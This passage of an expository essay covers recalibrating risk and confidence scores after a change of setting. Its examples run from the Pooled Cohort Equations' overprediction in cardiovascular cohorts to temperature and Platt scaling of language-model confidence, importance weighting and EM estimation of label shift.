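A much larger dispute about causes began after the Pooled Cohort Equations were published in 2013. The accompanying American guideline encouraged doctors to consider statins for people with a ten-year risk of at least 7.5%, so errors near that figure affected many patients. That year, Paul Ridker and Nancy Cook reported that the equations predicted too many cardiovascular events in three large cohorts. The American College of Cardiology's *Why Risk Calculators Produce Different Answers* (2015) describes these as clinical trial cohorts, whose members may be healthier than ordinary patients.

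In *An Analysis of Calibration and Discrimination Among Multiple Cardiovascular Risk Scores*, DeFilippis, Young and colleagues (2015) then tested the equations in MESA, a study that recruited people from six American communities in 2000–2002. They followed 4,227 participants aged 50 to 74 for about ten years. The equations predicted 387 events and 218 occurred, an overestimate of 78%. Among men with a predicted risk between 7.5% and 10%, only 3% had an event.

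Researchers proposed four main explanations, and each had different consequences for the equations:

- **Treatment.** Statins and other treatments may have prevented many of the predicted events. The equations could then be right about the risk without treatment, which is what a doctor needs to know when deciding whether to start a statin. Lowering the predictions would leave some people untreated who would benefit.
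- **Missed events.** If the studies failed to record some heart attacks and strokes, the records need correcting and the equations can stay as they are.
- **Healthier volunteers.** If people who join studies take better care of themselves, the equations may still be accurate for ordinary patients.
- **Older data.** If cardiovascular risk has fallen since the original studies, the equations are out of date and a refit is the right response.

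To test the first explanation, DeFilippis and colleagues looked at the 790 participants who had taken no aspirin, cholesterol-lowering drugs or blood pressure drugs during the study and had no procedure to reopen or bypass a coronary artery. The equations predicted 44 events in this group and 14 occurred, so the overestimate rose to 216%. This is evidence against treatment as the explanation, but it does not rule treatment out. Fourteen events is a small number. People whose health worsens are also likely to start one of these drugs, so those who never do are probably healthier than their risk factors suggest, a possibility DeFilippis and colleagues acknowledge.

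Simple arithmetic gives a better reason to doubt that statins explain most of the gap. About 44% of the MESA participants took a cholesterol-lowering drug, usually a statin, at some point. If all of these users had taken the drugs from the first day, and the drugs had prevented a third of their events, the total number of events would have fallen by about 15%, assuming users and non-users had the same underlying risk. The fall would have been larger if users were at higher risk, but 218 is 44% lower than 387.

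HCPLive's *Prediction Ratios for Atherosclerosis Cardiovascular Disease Factors Do Not Match Actual Use* reports that Cook and Ridker investigated the same question in the Women's Health Study. They found no explanation for the discrepancy in statins, artery procedures or missed events.

The best evidence for missed events comes from REGARDS, another American cohort. For participants with Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65, the researchers added heart attacks and strokes that appeared only in insurance claims. Among the 3,333 of these participants who might be considered for a statin, the added events made up about a quarter of the total. With them included, the equations predicted slightly too few events. In the larger group without the claims data, the predictions had been accurate for people at low risk and too high for people at high risk. Paul Muntner, who led the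 study, told The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, that roughly 40% of the cohort had started statins during the five-year follow-up, which would have lowered the event rate.

DeFilippis and colleagues searched MESA in a similar way and found far fewer missed events. Medicare claims for 3,175 participants contained 16 possible events beyond the 160 the study had already confirmed. Even if MESA had missed events at that rate throughout, the equations would still have predicted over 60% too many. The researchers also point out that billing records include false positives, so the REGARDS search may have counted some events that never happened. But two of the four cohorts behind the equations had looked for events more actively than MESA did, so differences in counting probably explain part of the overprediction.

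The volunteer explanation does not easily account for results from ordinary patients. In *Accuracy of the Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Risk Equation*, Rana tested the equations in a large population from Kaiser Permanente, an American health system. Among adults without diabetes whose predicted five-year risk was at least 5%, only 1.85% had an event. The original cohorts were also made up of volunteers, so any healthy-volunteer effect should already have lowered the equations' predictions somewhat.

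The remaining possible cause is the age of the data. In their own original cohorts, the equations overestimated risk by up to 38% in the most recent years of follow-up but were better calibrated in earlier years. This comparison is informative because the participants and methods were largely the same, although the participants had grown older. MDedge, a medical publisher, describes a revised version that left out the original Framingham data and added MESA and another newer cohort. The revised version had better calibration and discrimination, though one would expect a score fitted partly to MESA to do well on similar people.

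Older data therefore look like the largest single cause, with some contribution from missed events and treatment. None of these studies shows how much of the 78% each cause explains, or what had changed in the population. Swaminathan and colleagues cite lower intakes of salt and trans fats as a possible explanation for the MESA result, but DeFilippis and colleagues had only suggested diet as one of several factors they had not measured. American guidelines have since moved to PREVENT, which uses data from more recent patients, although no one had first established how much each cause contributed.

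### When people act on the score

Treatment is especially problematic when the score prompted it. Van den Boogaard and colleagues had earlier given low doses of haloperidol to intensive care patients whose predicted risk of delirium was above 50%. Delirium and deaths became less frequent, but this was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than the drug may have been responsible.

Suppose a preventive treatment does work and halves the risk. Doctors treat 100 patients whose predicted risk is 60%, and 30 develop delirium instead of 60. The score now seems to predict twice as many cases as it should. A refit lowers the predicted risk for such patients to 30%, below the 50% threshold for treatment, so doctors don't treat the next 100, and 60 of them develop delirium. This happens because the refitted probabilities are correct only for patients who receive treatment, and doctors use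 them to decide who needs it.

To avoid this, the hospital must estimate the risk without treatment. It cannot simply compare treated and untreated patients, because the two groups may differ in other ways, as they probably did in MESA. A randomised trial would solve that problem, but doctors may be unwilling to withhold a treatment they believe in.

Feedback can also make a harmful score look good. If doctors withdraw treatment because a score predicts that a patient will die, the patient's death counts as a correct prediction. The score could appear perfectly calibrated even if many of these patients would have survived with treatment. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) cites a warning by Lenert and colleagues that models in use change the data their performance depends on, and can become hazardous if nobody monitors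 them.

Decisions can also affect which outcomes people see. *Naive Calibration*, an economics paper, is about a decision-maker who compares past estimates with results selected in this way. For example, a manager may know the results only of projects that went ahead. These tend to be the ones with overoptimistic estimates, so their results are disappointing on average. A manager who concludes that all estimates are too high and lowers them becomes too pessimistic, and feedback makes the pessimism worse.

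Cao's predictor for coding agents would have a similar problem in use. Cao could check its confidence because the recorded runs had continued to the end. A developer who stopped runs early would often not learn how those runs would have ended, and the runs that finished would be a biased sample for refitting the map. Instead of stopping all of these runs, the developer could let a random share finish, but this would give up some of the savings.

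### The case for refitting without waiting

Swaminathan and colleagues' paper opens with an example that could support refitting before the cause is found. A heart attack score gives probabilities 20 times too low, so a patient with a 40% risk hears that it is 2% and goes without preventive treatment. If the hospital keeps using the score while it looks for the cause, more patients will make the same mistake. A rough correction would help those patients immediately.

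Jenkins and colleagues worry more about delay than about hasty refitting. EuroSCORE II replaced a heart surgery score that had come to badly overestimate deaths, but it appeared 13 years after the original. They argue that by the time researchers notice and correct such an error, it may already have led to wrong decisions and harm. They want hospitals to monitor scores continually and update them as new records arrive. In the fullest version of this proposal, each new patient's data could change the coefficients, which would leave little time to investigate the cause of an error before each update.

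The proposal relies on routine health records, which Jenkins and colleagues admit are often less complete and less accurate than research data. They also cite nine real examples in which a change in how a predictor was measured caused miscalibration. An automatic update would respond to such a change as if risk itself had changed. If a hospital later corrected its measurements, the updated score would be wrong until enough new data had accumulated.

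Swaminathan and colleagues accept that finding a cause takes expertise and data that may not be available. They do not oppose recalibration, and suggest that even a partial explanation can help researchers choose a better adjustment. A hospital can usually check some possible causes within days, such as whether it has changed a laboratory test or the definition of an outcome, or whether doctors have been treating patients because of the score. But working out how much each of four causes contributed to the overprediction in MESA takes a research programme, and few hospitals could wait for the result.

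A temporary refit is most useful when the cause is likely to persist and nobody's actions have affected the outcomes. The coding agents in Cao's study are a reasonable example. Cao did not find out why the predictor was so overconfident about GPT-5 mini's successes, but a separate calibration map for that model could correct the average confidence straight away. But without knowing the cause, the developer would have to test the correction again on the next version of the model.

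## Whether the intercept or the slope moves

A recalibration map, logit(q) = a · logit(p) + b, can go wrong in a new setting because the intercept b changes, the slope a changes, or both. The view that only the level needs resetting assumes that only b changes. If so, the new setting's base rate is enough to correct the map, and nobody has to label individual cases. If a changes too, someone has to compare individual predictions with their outcomes, because the base rate doesn't show whether high predictions are further off than low ones.

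Sometimes no choice of intercept a and slope b can correct a score's predictions. Suppose a risk score gives 10% to both a 45-year-old man who smokes and a 65-year-old man who doesn't, and smoking does less harm in the new population. The 10% is then too high for the smoker but still right for the non-smoker. Recalibration that uses only the score would give both men the same new risk. Correcting the error requires refitting the coefficient for smoking, as Tillmann and colleagues refitted SCORE's coefficients for Eastern Europe, or adding a variable that explains why smoking has a weaker effect.

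### Clinical scores in new populations

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) corrected only the intercept in *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*. Their model estimates the risk of medium or giant coronary aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the arteries. At the hospital in Suzhou where they built it, 2.4% of the children had such aneurysms. At a second hospital in Fuzhou, 9.7% did, but the model still predicted nearly five times as many cases there as there were. Changing the intercept made the predicted total match the actual total, but the calibration slope stayed at about 0.7, and predictions above 20% were still too high.

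The training procedure is a more likely cause of the error in Fuzhou than the difference in incidence, which is the researchers' explanation. A model built where aneurysms are rare should predict too few where they are common, but this one predicted far too many. Because aneurysms were so rare, the researchers had resampled the training data until 49% of the children in it had one, and they give this as the reason for a similar error in Suzhou. The model's average prediction was about 42% for the Suzhou children held back for testing and 46% for those in Fuzhou. Moving from a base rate of 49% to the true one lowers the log-odds by 3.7 in Suzhou and 2.2 in Fuzhou, so the model needed a large downward correction at both hospitals.

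It is less clear whether the slope moved. The slope was 0.94 in Suzhou and 0.72 in Fuzhou, but the Fuzhou estimate is based on only 43 cases and has a 95% interval of 0.35 to 1.09.

*Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia* (Fortuin‐de Smidt, Wennberg and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence of a wrong slope. The researchers applied five diabetes scores to 1,607 Ghanaians (some of them migrants), 515 black South Africans in Soweto and 3,044 people in northern Sweden. In the two African cohorts, the scores predicted between 8% and 90% of the cases that occurred, and the slopes ranged from 0.23 to 0.62. Fitting a new intercept and slope in each cohort reduced the average calibration error to 3.4 percentage points or less, although the researchers appear to have measured the error on the same people they used for the fitting.

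Among the Ghanaians, a Framingham diabetes score that includes blood tests had the best level but the worst slope. It predicted 90% as many cases as occurred, so comparing the totals would have suggested that it needed almost no correction. But its slope was 0.37, so when it gave one person ten times the odds of another, the true odds were typically only about 2.3 times as high.

This study changed the outcome as well as the population. The scores were made for diabetes, but the researchers used them to predict dysglycaemia, which also includes prediabetes. That outcome is much more common, and its link with risk factors such as waist size could be weaker. The Swedish results suggest that the new outcome matters a good deal. One of the five scores comes from Finland, one from France and two from the United States, yet all four ranked the Swedes poorly, with c-statistics of about 0.6.

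### One language model on three sets of maths problems

*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* gives the fitted slope and intercept for the same language models on several benchmarks, so we can see which one moves. Five open-weight models answered word problems from GSM8K, SVAMP and GSMHard, which uses GSM8K problems with much larger numbers. Each model then saw its own answer and gave a probability that it was true. The study fitted a Platt map to this self-check score on each benchmark, using between 700 and 7,473 problems, and tested it on other problems from the same benchmark.

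These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Slope | Intercept | A raw 0.90 becomes | ECE before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.097 → 0.059 |
| SVAMP | 82.7% | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.099 → 0.039 |
| GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.57 | −1.74 | 0.38 | 0.333 → 0.087 |

The slope hardly changes between GSM8K and GSMHard. The intercept falls by 2.22, close to the 2.16 drop in the log-odds of a correct answer (from 1.54 to −0.62). Pure label shift would produce this pattern, because it leaves the slope unchanged and moves the intercept by the change in log-odds.

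A developer who had only the GSM8K map and the model's accuracy on GSMHard could therefore have calculated an intercept of −1.68. With that intercept, a raw confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.37, almost the same as the 0.38 from the map fitted on GSMHard.

The match is probably closer than the data justify. The accuracies come from the test problems and the parameters from the fitting problems, and even GSMHard's own map had an ECE of 0.087 on the test problems. The change of setting was also unusually narrow, since only the arithmetic got harder and the kind of problem stayed the same.

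### The other four models

The comparison between GSM8K and GSMHard comes out less neatly for some of the other models:

| Model | Accuracy | Change in log-odds of accuracy | Change in intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.4% → 35.0% | −2.16 | −2.22 | 0.53 → 0.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.5% → 25.8% | −2.29 | −2.43 | 0.65 → 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 65.0% → 32.0% | −1.37 | −1.75 | 0.05 → 0.07 |
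| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 95.8% → 81.0% | −1.68 | −2.92 | 0.39 → 0.52 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 93.8% → 70.1% | −1.86 | −1.88 | 0.18 → 0.11 |

The intercept falls in all five models, and in three of them the fall is within 0.15 of the change in log-odds. Qwen3-8B-Thinking is the clear exception, partly because the intercept is the map's output, on the logit scale, for a raw confidence of 50%, which this model almost never gives. Its raw ECE on GSMHard was 0.183, and would have been 0.190 if the model had always been certain, so nearly all its scores must have been close to 1. At a raw confidence of 0.999, the GSM8K map gives 0.986 and the GSMHard map gives 0.901. This fall of 2.0 in log-odds is much nearer than the fall in the intercept to the 1.68 that label shift predicts. A small change in slope, fitted to scores far from 50%, produced a large change in the intercept.

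The same problem explains the strangest map in the study. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct on SVAMP, the fitted slope is −0.30 and the intercept 6.02, so a higher raw confidence gives a lower adjusted one. The model was right on 94% of the test problems. If it did as well on the 700 fitting problems, there were only about 40 wrong answers to determine the slope from, and nearly every score was close to 1. At a raw confidence of 0.9999, close to where most of the scores lie, the SVAMP map gives 0.963 and the model's GSM8K map gives 0.966. The maps differ more at 0.90, where there were hardly any data, giving 0.995 and 0.89 respectively.

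DeepSeek-R1-8B fits the pattern trivially. Its slope is near zero, so its calibration map assigns every answer a confidence close to the benchmark's accuracy, and the intercept must follow the base rate.

The intercept doesn't track small changes in accuracy well. From GSM8K to SVAMP, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 0.28 for Llama-3.2-3B, but the intercept fell by 0.27. Differences of this size may be mostly noise in the fitting.

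The slopes vary much more between models than between GSM8K and GSMHard. They range from 0.05 to 0.79 across the five models, while no model's slope changes by more than 0.14 between the two benchmarks. This suggests a developer might reuse a slope for the same model on a related task, but has little reason to reuse it for a different model.

### What temperature scaling cannot correct

Temperature scaling has no intercept, so it can fail badly when accuracy falls below 50%. Shen (2026) proved in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* that if every raw confidence is above 50% and the model is right less than half the time, the ECE exceeds 0.5 minus the accuracy at every temperature. No temperature can bring a confidence that starts above 50% below it, so the average confidence also stays above 50%, and the ECE is always at least the gap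 between average confidence and accuracy.

Shen tested this on eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with each multiple-choice answer. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which invites common misconceptions. In 8 of the 22 combinations of model and benchmark, the best temperature was 100, the top of the search range. A temperature of 100 moves a stated confidence of 95% to 51%.

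Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, was right on 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions, so its ECE could not fall below 0.276. Temperature scaling left it at 0.283. Going by the reported accuracies, five of the eight combinations ended within one percentage point of their lowest possible ECE, and the other three within about three points.

Platt scaling reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5-0.5B on TruthfulQA to 0.060, because its intercept can lower confidence below 50%. But the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.477, slightly worse than random ordering. A user could therefore estimate from the adjusted scores roughly how often the model was right, but couldn't use them to decide which answers to trust.

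When accuracy is above 50%, temperature scaling can correct average confidence, but only by changing the slope. Suppose a model always states 90% confidence and is right 88% of the time on one benchmark and 69% on another. The temperatures that correct it are 1.1 and 2.7, which correspond to slopes of 0.91 and 0.36. Changing only the intercept would have corrected it equally well. Qwen2.5-7B had almost exactly these accuracies on ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, and its best temperature rose from 0.97 to 8.94. A change in temperature is therefore weak evidence that the slope of a two-parameter map would have moved.

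Shen also compared shared temperatures with separate ones, using the 14 combinations of model and benchmark that temperature scaling could correct. The mean ECE was 0.157 with one temperature for everything, 0.155 with one for each benchmark and 0.072 with one for each combination. Shen attributes this halving of the error to knowing the model. But the comparison doesn't include one temperature per model shared by both benchmarks, and the two temperatures for Qwen2.5-7B suggest that this might also have done poorly.

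Temperature scaling's lack of an intercept matters less when accuracy is higher. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared several calibration maps on three benchmarks where average accuracy was between 49% and 72%. For the best confidence signal, the average calibration error was 0.267 before correction, 0.080 after temperature scaling and 0.060 after Platt scaling, which does fit an intercept.

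Shen's limit applies to a single confidence number. A developer can also apply the temperature earlier, to the model's probabilities for all the tokens it might write. Because there are thousands of possible tokens, a high temperature can push the chosen token's probability far below 50%. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* applied the temperature this way for a second kind of confidence, the average probability of the tokens in the final answer. On GSMHard, where Llama-3.1-8B was right 35% of the time, the ECE fell from 0.622 to 0.091, which is lower than the 0.15 possible under Shen's limit.

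### Imported corrections that go too far

The study then took maps fitted to this answer-token confidence on one benchmark or model and applied them to another without refitting. The table shows the change in ECE on the target, so negative numbers are improvements. "Llama" is Llama-3.1-8B and "Qwen" is Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

| Fitted on → used on | ECE with no map | Change with isotonic map | Change with temperature |
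|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K → Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | −0.209 | −0.083 |
| Llama, GSMHard → Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | +0.189 | +0.213 |
| Qwen, GSM8K → Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | −0.034 | −0.054 |
| Qwen, GSMHard → Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | +0.242 | −0.011 |
| Llama, GSM8K → Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | −0.003 | −0.002 |
| Qwen, GSM8K → Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | +0.458 | +0.658 |
| Llama, GSMHard → Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | −0.185 | −0.003 |
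| Qwen, GSMHard → Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | −0.527 | −0.318 |

Calibration maps fitted on GSM8K always helped on the harder GSMHard, but maps fitted on GSMHard usually did harm on GSM8K. Both models were overconfident on both benchmarks, so every map lowered confidence, and the harm came from lowering it too much. On GSM8K, Llama's accuracy was 82% and its average confidence was about 99%, which the temperature fitted on GSMHard lowered to about 45%. The temperature fitted on GSM8K lowered confidence too little on GSMHard, but it still improved calibration.

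As a rough rule, if both settings need a correction in the same direction, an imported correction reduces the average error as long as it is less than twice the size of the one needed. Llama's confidence on GSM8K needed to come down by 17 points, and the imported temperature lowered it by more than 50.

The worst result in the table comes from using Qwen's GSM8K temperature of 3.90 on Llama, whose own temperature was 1.82. The resulting ECE of 0.824 equals Llama's accuracy, which means that the average confidence had dropped almost to zero. A similar drop probably explains why the ECE improved in the last row, because on GSMHard a confidence near zero is closer to Llama's 35% accuracy than the original 97% was. But the Brier score was 0.306, worse than the 0.23 from stating 35% every time.

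None of these transfers included an intercept, but those by Yeh and colleagues did. Their system rewrites a model's answer with phrases such as "probably" so that a reader's impression matches a calibrated probability. Three language models stood in for the readers. The system's best confidence signal is the share of 20 answers to the same question that agree in meaning with the most common one. The researchers fitted a Platt map to this signal on each of three benchmarks and applied each map to all three.

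Every calibration map reduced the average error across the five models tested when it was applied to a benchmark other than the one it was fitted on. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension benchmark, the map fitted on TruthfulQA reduced the error by 57%, compared with 59% for SQuAD's own map. On TruthfulQA, the map fitted on SQuAD reduced the error by 50%, compared with 45% for TruthfulQA's own. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 33 points on both benchmarks, so both needed about the same correction. On MMLU, the excess was only 18 points, so its map corrected less, reducing the error by 31% on SQuAD and 34% on TruthfulQA.

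Yeh and colleagues also report that a map fitted on TruthfulQA reduced error on MMLU by 62%, compared with 50% for MMLU's own map. They suggest that overconfidence on MMLU was too slight for its own map to learn a reliable correction. These figures are hard to interpret because the percentage and absolute reductions together imply a starting error of about 0.33 for the TruthfulQA map and 0.21 for the MMLU map, although both tests should have started from the same uncorrected answers.

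### One map or several

Even within a single task, one slope and one intercept may be a compromise between cases that need different corrections. Lin and colleagues tested this for 14 models that revise computer code. They grouped cases with similar code and similar model confidence, fitted a separate Platt map to each group, and corrected each new case with the map of the group it most resembled. They compared the result with one map for the whole task.

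One map was nearly enough for fixing bugs and security flaws. It left an ECE of 0.08 or less when the lowest token probability was the confidence score, and local maps improved on this only slightly. The third task was to revise code in response to a reviewer's comment. When the researchers counted a revision as correct if it brought the code closer to the accepted version, one map left an average ECE of 0.185 across the 14 models, and local maps reduced this to 0.104.

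The third task may have needed several maps partly because the setting changed. Lin and colleagues fitted the maps for this task on one collection of code reviews and tested them on another, which they had also reworded to keep the models from recognising it. For the other two tasks, the fitting and test data came from the same benchmark. Lin and colleagues also tried dozens of ways of forming the groups and reported the best, which favours the local maps.

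If groups of cases need different intercepts, a developer who sees the overall intercept move cannot tell whether questions within the groups have become harder or users are asking more questions from the harder groups.

When the confidence score was the average token probability, five of the 14 models had a single bug-repair map with almost no slope, which gave every repair about the same confidence. The averages differed very little between right and wrong repairs. The maps also used the probability itself instead of its logit, so a useful slope would have had to be very steep, and the fitting procedure penalised steep slopes. On a new task, such a map would give every answer a confidence roughly equal to the old task's accuracy.

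### Importing the slope and fitting the intercept

These results suggest a compromise, which is to keep the slope from the benchmark and set the intercept locally. The Llama-3.1-8B maps for the self-check score show what this would do to a raw confidence of 0.90:

| Adjustment | GSM8K map used on GSMHard | GSMHard map used on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Imported slope and intercept | 0.84 | 0.38 |
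| Imported slope, intercept of zero | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Imported slope, intercept adjusted for the target's accuracy | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| Map fitted on the target | 0.38 | 0.84 |

In both directions, the imported intercept causes most of the error, and dropping it works better than keeping it. The intercepts differ by 2.22, which multiplies the odds by about nine. The difference between the slopes changes the odds at this confidence by only 9%.

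Dropping the intercept works here because the slopes were fitted together with intercepts. A temperature fitted on its own partly reflects the benchmark's base rate, as in the example of the model that always states 90%. Reusing it elsewhere carries over some of that base rate, even though the map has no intercept.

The clinical results give less support for keeping the slope. After Li and colleagues reset the level of the American equations in northern China, the predictions were still too high for high-risk men, who most needed an accurate figure. A new intercept would have improved the diabetes score very little, because its total was already almost correct and the error was in its slope of 0.37.

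A new slope also makes the old intercept wrong, even if the base rate is unchanged. In a cardiovascular score, a lower slope raises most predictions, so the intercept has to be lowered to keep the average right. This gives developers another reason to fit the intercept last and where the system will run.

Yeh and colleagues imported the intercepts along with the slopes, and the maps still helped. Average accuracy on their benchmarks ranged from 49% to 72%, a difference of about 1 in log-odds. That is less than half the difference between GSM8K and GSMHard for Llama-3.1-8B. Keeping the old intercept is less risky for a developer who expects similar accuracy in the new setting, but that expectation is a guess until somebody has checked some answers there.

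## Whether the shift can be corrected without labels from the new setting

The GSM8K map for Llama-3.1-8B worked almost perfectly on GSMHard once its intercept matched the model's accuracy there, but someone had to check answers to measure that accuracy. Unlabelled data are much easier to collect. As soon as people use a system, its developer has their questions and the system's answers and confidence scores, but doesn't know which answers are right. Two statistical methods are meant to correct a recalibration map from this information alone: importance weighting, which assumes covariate shift, and expectation-maximisation, which assumes label shift.

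### Importance weighting

Covariate shift changes only the mix of questions, so a developer can imitate the deployment mix by weighting each benchmark question x by w(x), its frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in the benchmark.

In the earlier example, the weights were 1.8 for legal questions and 0.2 for arithmetic questions. Among 100 benchmark answers with 0.8 confidence, 30 of the 50 legal ones and 45 of the 50 arithmetic ones were right. The weighted number of correct answers is 1.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 45 = 63, out of a weighted total of 100. A map fitted with these weights therefore converts 0.8 to 63%, the correct figure for the new users, instead of 75%.

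Afrin and Shihab prove the general result for any recalibration map and any loss, such as the Brier score:

average loss in the target = average of w(x) · loss in the source

Each question's expected loss is the same in both settings, and multiplying by w(x) converts its frequency in the benchmark to its frequency in the target. The map that minimises the weighted loss on the benchmark is therefore also the best map of its kind for the target.

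Developers rarely know the weights, so they estimate them by training a classifier to tell source questions from target questions. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each, a question's weight is c/(1 − c), where c is the classifier's probability that the question came from the target.

The method also needs overlap between the settings, because no weight can make up for a kind of question that the benchmark lacks. Even with overlap, uneven weights reduce how much information the answers give. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². In the example it is 61, so the 100 weighted answers give about as much information as 61 unweighted ones.

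Covariate shift doesn't always require a correction. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that calibration carries over if and only if the source and target cases have the same average chance of being right at every confidence level. If the arithmetic and legal answers with 0.8 confidence had both been right 75% of the time, the change in the mix would not have made calibration worse.

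Dong and colleagues also developed a training method based on this condition and tested it on three collections of images of digits. They trained classifiers on two of the collections and tested them on the third, using its images but not its labels. These are the expected calibration errors for two of the nine tests:

| Correction | ResNet20, postal digits | LeNet-5, house numbers |
|---|---|---|
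| None | 0.091 | 0.619 |
| Temperature scaling on the source | 0.091 | 0.613 |
| Importance weighting (TransCal) | 0.084 | 0.637 |
| Dong and colleagues' method | 0.053 | 0.215 |
| Calibration with target labels | 0.022 | 0.010 |

Importance weighting hardly helped in either test. The likely reason, according to *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026), is that weighting methods still calibrate on source images and so overestimate accuracy on target images. The new method did much better on house numbers, where the shift was larger, but its error there was still about 20 times the error with target labels.

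### Estimating the base rate by expectation-maximisation

Under label shift, the prior-odds correction needs only the target's base rate. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, showed how to estimate it from unlabelled cases with an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm:

1. Take the source's base rate as the first guess for the target's.
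2. Adjust the probability of every new case with the prior-odds correction, using the current guess.
3. Average the adjusted probabilities, and take this average as the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose a model is well calibrated on a benchmark, where it answers half the questions correctly and gives 0.8 confidence to half of its answers and 0.2 to the rest. Then 80% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones have a confidence of 0.8. In the new setting, only 32% of all its answers have that confidence. The algorithm's estimate of the model's accuracy starts at 50% and falls to 39%, 32%, 28% and so on, down to 20%. At 20%, the correction turns 0.8 into 0.50 and 0.2 into 0.06. The average of the adjusted confidences is also 20%, so the estimate stops changing.

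Saerens and colleagues tested the algorithm on medical data about diabetes, breast cancer and liver disorders. They trained neural networks on equal numbers of positive and negative cases, then applied them to sets in which 20% of the cases were positive. The algorithm's estimates of that share averaged 24.8%, 18.0% and 24.6%, respectively. For diabetes, the correction raised classification accuracy from 67% to 76%, close to the 78% achieved with the true base rate. However, the researchers created the shift by leaving out positive cases, so the label-shift assumption was guaranteed to hold.

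They also proposed a likelihood-ratio test of whether the base rate has changed at all. On simulated data, it detected a change in all 80 runs where there was one and gave no false alarm in the 10 where there was none. But the test also assumes label shift, so other kinds of shift could produce a significant result.

The algorithm depends on good calibration in the source setting. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), it converges to the true base rate only if the classifier is completely calibrated. Suppose a model's average confidence on its own benchmark is 90% but its accuracy is 80%. Even if nothing changes in deployment, the first update raises the estimated base rate of correct answers from 80% to 90%. Temperature scaling can leave such an error because it has no intercept. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at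 Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found a bias like this on an image dataset even without any shift, and recommends calibration methods that correct it before the algorithm runs.

### Why unlabelled data are not enough

In the example, label shift could explain why the share of answers with 0.8 confidence fell from 50% to 32%, but users may instead be asking fewer of the questions that the model finds easy. If only the mix of questions changed, answers with 0.8 confidence are still right 80% of the time and overall accuracy is 39%. Under label sh, only half of those answers are right and overall accuracy is 20%. The developer sees the same questions and scores in both cases, but importance weighting would leave the calibration map unchanged, while EM would lower 0.8 to 0.50. Checking a few dozen of the answers with 0.8 confidence would probably show which explanation is right.

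Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can avoid this problem without further assumptions. Two targets can have identical unlabelled data, in which every case has the same input and score, even though 25% of the answers are right in one target and 75% in the other. Any method receives the same information about both, so it must give the same confidence q for both. Its errors, |q − 0.25| and |q − 0.75|, add up to at least 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more. The larger error is smallest when q is 50%, which is wrong by 25 percentage points in both targets.

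More unlabelled data would not help, nor would asking the model more questions about its own answers, because the replies would be the same in both targets. The proof shows that the success of label-free methods depends on an assumption that the unlabelled data cannot confirm. It concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that these methods usually fail.

A developer who knows the base rate in the new setting must still decide how to adjust each score. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, studies this problem in banking, where a lender may have an estimate of the share of borrowers who will default before it knows which ones. In the example, suppose the developer learns that accuracy in the new setting is 20%. The prior-odds correction gives adjusted confidences of 0.50 and 0.06, while multiplying every score by the same factor gives 0.41 and 0.10. Both pairs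 average 20%, so without individual labels the developer must assume a kind of shift to choose between them. At the low probabilities common in heart disease, the two corrections nearly agree, which is one reason dividing every score by the same number worked so well for the Framingham score in Britain.

### Thirteen AI judges in eight domains

Afrin and Shihab also tested both methods on language models that act as judges. A judge is given a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, and outputs the probability that the other model's answer is correct. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, generated the answers to be judged. The test used 40 questions from each of eight domains, including school mathematics, reading comprehension, summarisation and programming.

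The main experiment used eight open judges with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers fitted recalibration maps for every judge and every ordered pair of domains, using 24 labelled answers from the source domain, and tested them on 24 answers from the target domain. This gave 448 transfers. Another 16 target answers served as a small local sample. The total rose to 1,176 transfers with the addition of four newer judges, one commercial judge (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5) and a repeat of the main experiment with answers from a second small model.

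The average Brier score of the raw confidences in the main experiment was 0.414. Adding each method's average change gives these results:

| Method | Target labels | Average Brier score | Transfers made worse than raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0 | 0.414 | |
| Temperature from one other domain | 0 | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature from all seven other domains | 0 | 0.251 | 17% |
| Platt map from one other domain | 0 | 0.362 | 34% |
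| Platt map with importance weighting | 0 | 0.362 | 34% |
| Platt map with EM correction for label shift | 0 | 0.437 | 49% |
| Temperature fitted on the target | 16 | 0.243 | 9% |
| Platt map fitted on the target | 16 | 0.278 | 12% |
| Always 50% | 0 | 0.250 | |

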